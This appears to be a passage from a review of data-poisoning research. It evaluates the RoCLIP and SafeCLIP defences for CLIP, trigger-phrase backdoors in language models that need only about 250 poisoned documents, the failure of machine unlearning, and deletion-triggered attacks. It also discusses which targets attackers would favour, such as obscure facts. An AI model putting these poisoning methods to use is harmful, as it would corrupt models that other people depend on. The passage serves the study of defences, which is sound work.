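Yang and colleagues designed RoCLIP around the fact that, early in training, a model learns correct image-caption pairs faster than poisoned ones. For example, it soon learns to match birds with captions about birds because it sees thousands of correctly captioned bird photographs, but it is slower to match an aeroplane image with bird captions when the training data contains only a few copies of that image with such captions.

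1. Keep a changing pool of random captions, about 2% as many as there are training pairs.
2. On every third pass through the data, train each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own.
3. On the other passes, train with the original captions.
4. Throughout, use augmentation: crop, flip, recolour and blur the images, and swap, delete or replace words in the captions.

Most clean images get a suitable caption from the pool. The poisoned aeroplane image usually gets a caption about aeroplanes or something unrelated, which undoes part of what the model learned from the bird captions.

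In the main test, Yang and colleagues trained models on a million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 16 targets and 50 poisons for each. Ordinary CLIP assigned 15 targets to the poison class and RoCLIP assigned two, so the attack still succeeded on 12.5% of targets. Differences between targets cannot explain such a large fall, but the 12.5% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 38% even if the 16 outcomes were independent.

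RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was lower than CLIP's, at 6.6% against 9.6% on ImageNet, a loss of almost a third, and 30.1% against 34.9% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar, which understates the difference. Both models are weak classifiers because a million image-text pairs is very little data for CLIP. When Yang and colleagues trained a new last layer on labelled images, RoCLIP's features did better than CLIP's, with 79.0% accuracy against 70.5% on CIFAR-10.

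A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separates the pool from the augmentation. The accuracy figures are for a new last layer trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 62.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 60.1% |
| Pool and augmentation | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone prevented most of the attacks and gave the best accuracy. The success rates are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight targets, and the difference between 12.5% and 0% may be a single target. The pool clearly works by itself, but this experiment cannot show that combining it with augmentation gives more protection than augmentation alone. The main test cannot show this either, because RoCLIP used augmentation and ordinary CLIP did not.

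Yang and colleagues also tested RoCLIP against stronger attacks. When poisons made up 1% of the data, the attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP but only 12.5% of the time against RoCLIP. In this test, RoCLIP used the pool on every second pass, which reduced performance somewhat. They also tried an adaptive attack, choosing targets and poison classes that look alike, such as dogs and cats, so that the pool itself might supply a caption of the wrong class. They report that RoCLIP remained effective. A harder test would let the attacker write captions that mention both the aeroplane and a bird, which might make the poisons look like ordinary pairs early in training.

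SafeCLIP, introduced in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), sorts image-caption pairs instead of replacing captions. It first trains the image and caption networks separately, so that the model cannot learn to associate an image with a false caption, and then trains them together briefly at a low learning rate. After that, it applies the CLIP loss only to pairs whose image and caption already have similar embeddings, and uses the rest to keep training each network separately. The attack success rate fell from 93.75% to 0%, reportedly without harming performance.

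The starting rate is 15 out of 16, the same as in the RoCLIP test, which suggests that SafeCLIP was also tested on 16 targets. If so, the data are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 21% under SafeCLIP. The difference between two successful attacks in 16 against RoCLIP and none against SafeCLIP could also easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.48$), so these results do not establish that SafeCLIP protects individual targets better than RoCLIP.

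### Does a larger model need more poisons?

The largest experiment on poisoning during the initial training of language models is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every size, even though they made up a far smaller share of the largest dataset, which was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's strength, as it is with image classifiers. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished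 model.

All of these attacks were backdoors that rely on a trigger phrase, so they do not show that 250 documents could change a model's answer to one chosen question. Because a rare trigger phrase appears in hardly any clean documents, adding clean data does little to counteract the poisoned ones. For a question about a historical date, however, a larger collection of web pages will usually contain more pages with the correct date, and the attacker may need more false ones to outweigh them.

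The results on image-text models fit this reasoning only loosely. When Carlini and Terzis used 15 poisons instead of three on a dataset five times as large, the success rate fell from 40% to 20%. If only the number of poisons mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. However, the two datasets have different kinds of captions, and the attackers took their target photographs from the smaller one. The LAION-400M results show that 1,000 poisons per target can be enough, but fewer might also have worked. The lethal dose conjecture also implies that the number of poisons needed should grow with the training set, if the target always takes the same number of clean samples to learn.

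The attacker's best targets may therefore be facts that few pages mention. A false claim added to an obscure Wikipedia article just before a snapshot would face little competing evidence, whereas a false date for a famous battle would contradict thousands of other pages. Experiments with trigger phrases cannot test this, because they do not vary how much clean data supports the correct answer.

Defences that search a finished model for its trigger phrase would not help against an attack on one question either.

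### Unlearning the poisons after training

A developer who discovers poisoned samples in the training data of a finished model can delete them and train again, but retraining a large model takes a great deal of computation. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the finished model with a fraction of that computation.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under conditions that favoured the defender. They gave each method the complete list of poisons and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. The methods work in several ways:

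- continuing to train on the remaining clean data, with or without added noise
- reversing the training steps that the poisons caused, a method called gradient ascent
- retraining only the last few layers
- weakening the weights that matter more for the poisons than for the rest of the data

The test on single targets used gradient matching against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Results on image models were generally averages over eight runs. No method matched full retraining on both accuracy and removal of the attack. Continued training on clean data kept accuracy high but typically left the targeted attack working. SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one on clean data but not on the poisons, failed completely against the targeted attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack on ResNet-18. Pawelczyk and colleagues show the remaining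 attack success rates in a bar chart, which makes it easier to rank the methods than to read an exact rate for each.

The language-model test used GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews. The attack was a backdoor attack, in which the poisoned samples contained a trigger word such as "Disney" and the aim was to make the model misjudge reviews containing that word. Gradient ascent, which had helped with ResNet-18, did not bring a similar improvement. A method that works on a small image classifier may therefore fail on a language model, even a small one.

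A model can have high overall accuracy even when unlearning has failed. In a separate test with indiscriminate poisons, continued training on clean data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method usually failed against targeted poisons, which had hardly lowered accuracy.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models built on ResNet-18 features. First, poisons move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary images do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, poisons move the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the updates that clean data produce, so more training on clean data hardly moves the weights back, however well it preserves accuracy. If this also holds for deep networks, unlearning has to use the poisons themselves.

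Other attacks may be easier to unlearn. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 models trained with thousands of wrong labels or backdoor images, and finds that results vary greatly with the attack and setting. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", recommends testing with poisoning because its effect is not memorised text. A language model can stop reproducing a deleted document but keep the behaviour it learned from it.

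The defender rarely has a complete list of poisons. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even full retraining fails against backdoors in this case, because the model relearns the trigger from the poisons left in the data. Retraining could also fail against an attack on a single target if enough poisons remain.

Deleting training data can even trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds poisons aimed at one test sample, along with other points that cancel their effect. The model classifies the target correctly at first. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the second group, perhaps under a privacy law, and the poisons take effect once the developer complies. Exact retraining does not prevent this, because it removes the points that were cancelling the poisons' effect.

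### What it costs to test many targets

On small image classifiers, a thorough test might use 20 targets, with eight models for each target both with and without the defence, for a total of 320 training runs. According to Yang and colleagues, the 32 image-text models in the experiments by Carlini and Terzis took 3,200 GPU hours, or about 100 hours each. The dataset had 3 million pairs, less than a hundredth the size of LAION-400M. Even at that size, 320 runs would take 32,000 GPU hours, or more than five months on a machine with eight GPUs.

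Researchers therefore usually put many targets into one model. This works for attacks without a trigger because each set of poisons affects mainly its own target, but the results are no longer independent. A particular order of training images, or choice of captions in RoCLIP's pool, may favour the defence for all 16 targets. If the correlation between targets in the same run is only 0.1, the formula used earlier for repeated runs on one target makes 16 targets equivalent to about six independent trials. The true correlation is unknown, and nobody can estimate it from a single run.

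Attacking many targets at once also increases the number of poisons in the training data. Carlini and colleagues inserted 20,000, whereas an attacker with one target would insert 1,000. A filter based on detecting unusual groups might catch the larger number more easily, but a defence that can tolerate only a fixed number of poisons would appear less effective than it is against a single-target attack.

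Using less data is another way to reduce computation. Yang and colleagues trained on a million pairs instead of the 3 million used by Carlini and Terzis, and expected this to make the attack more successful. A stronger attack is a harder test of the defence, but the number of poisons the defence can withstand may not hold for larger datasets. Souly and colleagues instead trained models of increasing size and looked for a trend, which is a better basis for predicting results for models larger than those they tested.

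For unlearning, Pawelczyk and colleagues found a test that needs only one trained model. The tester adds random noise $\xi_i$ to some training images, keeps a record of it, and asks the model to unlearn those images. For each one, the tester then computes

$$I_i=\frac{\langle \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i),\ \xi_i\rangle}{s\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i)\|},$$

where $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, these values average about zero. A clearly positive average means that unlearning was incomplete. By this measure, none of the eight methods removed every trace from ResNet-18, although most of them had passed a standard check based on the loss for each deleted image. The test is cheap because every altered image supplies a measurement, but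 it detects leftover traces in general and cannot tell whether a particular target would still get the poison class.

### Easy and hard targets in larger models

As on CIFAR-10, some targets may be much easier to attack than others. In the LAION-400M experiment, 1,000 poisons succeeded on six targets and failed on four. Only one model was trained, so the split could be due to lasting differences between the photographs or to luck in that run.

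The measures that Xu and colleagues developed for CIFAR-10 could help to choose targets, but some would be hard to use at this scale. Training 100 clean CLIP models to measure ergodic prediction accuracy would take about 10,000 GPU hours, even on 3 million pairs. The poisoning distance needs only the weights of a finished model, and Xu and colleagues suggest it for people who want to assess how vulnerable their own data are in a large published model. They tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

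They also looked for differences between targets in latent diffusion models, which generate images. In the attack they used, the attacker alters an innocent-looking base image so that a model trained on it learns the style of a copyrighted picture that is not in the training data. The first target was a drawing of the riverfront in Tübingen in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the base image was a watercolour of the same scene.

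The attack worked with a sharp base image. As Xu and colleagues blurred the base, the style faded from the generated pictures, and beyond a certain amount of blur the model learned nothing useful. The attack failed when they used a copyrighted picture in the same style but with a much simpler layout. These are a few visual examples with no success rates and no defence tested, and copying a style is a different goal from changing one label. They suggest that the choice of target also matters for generative models, but they don't show how much.
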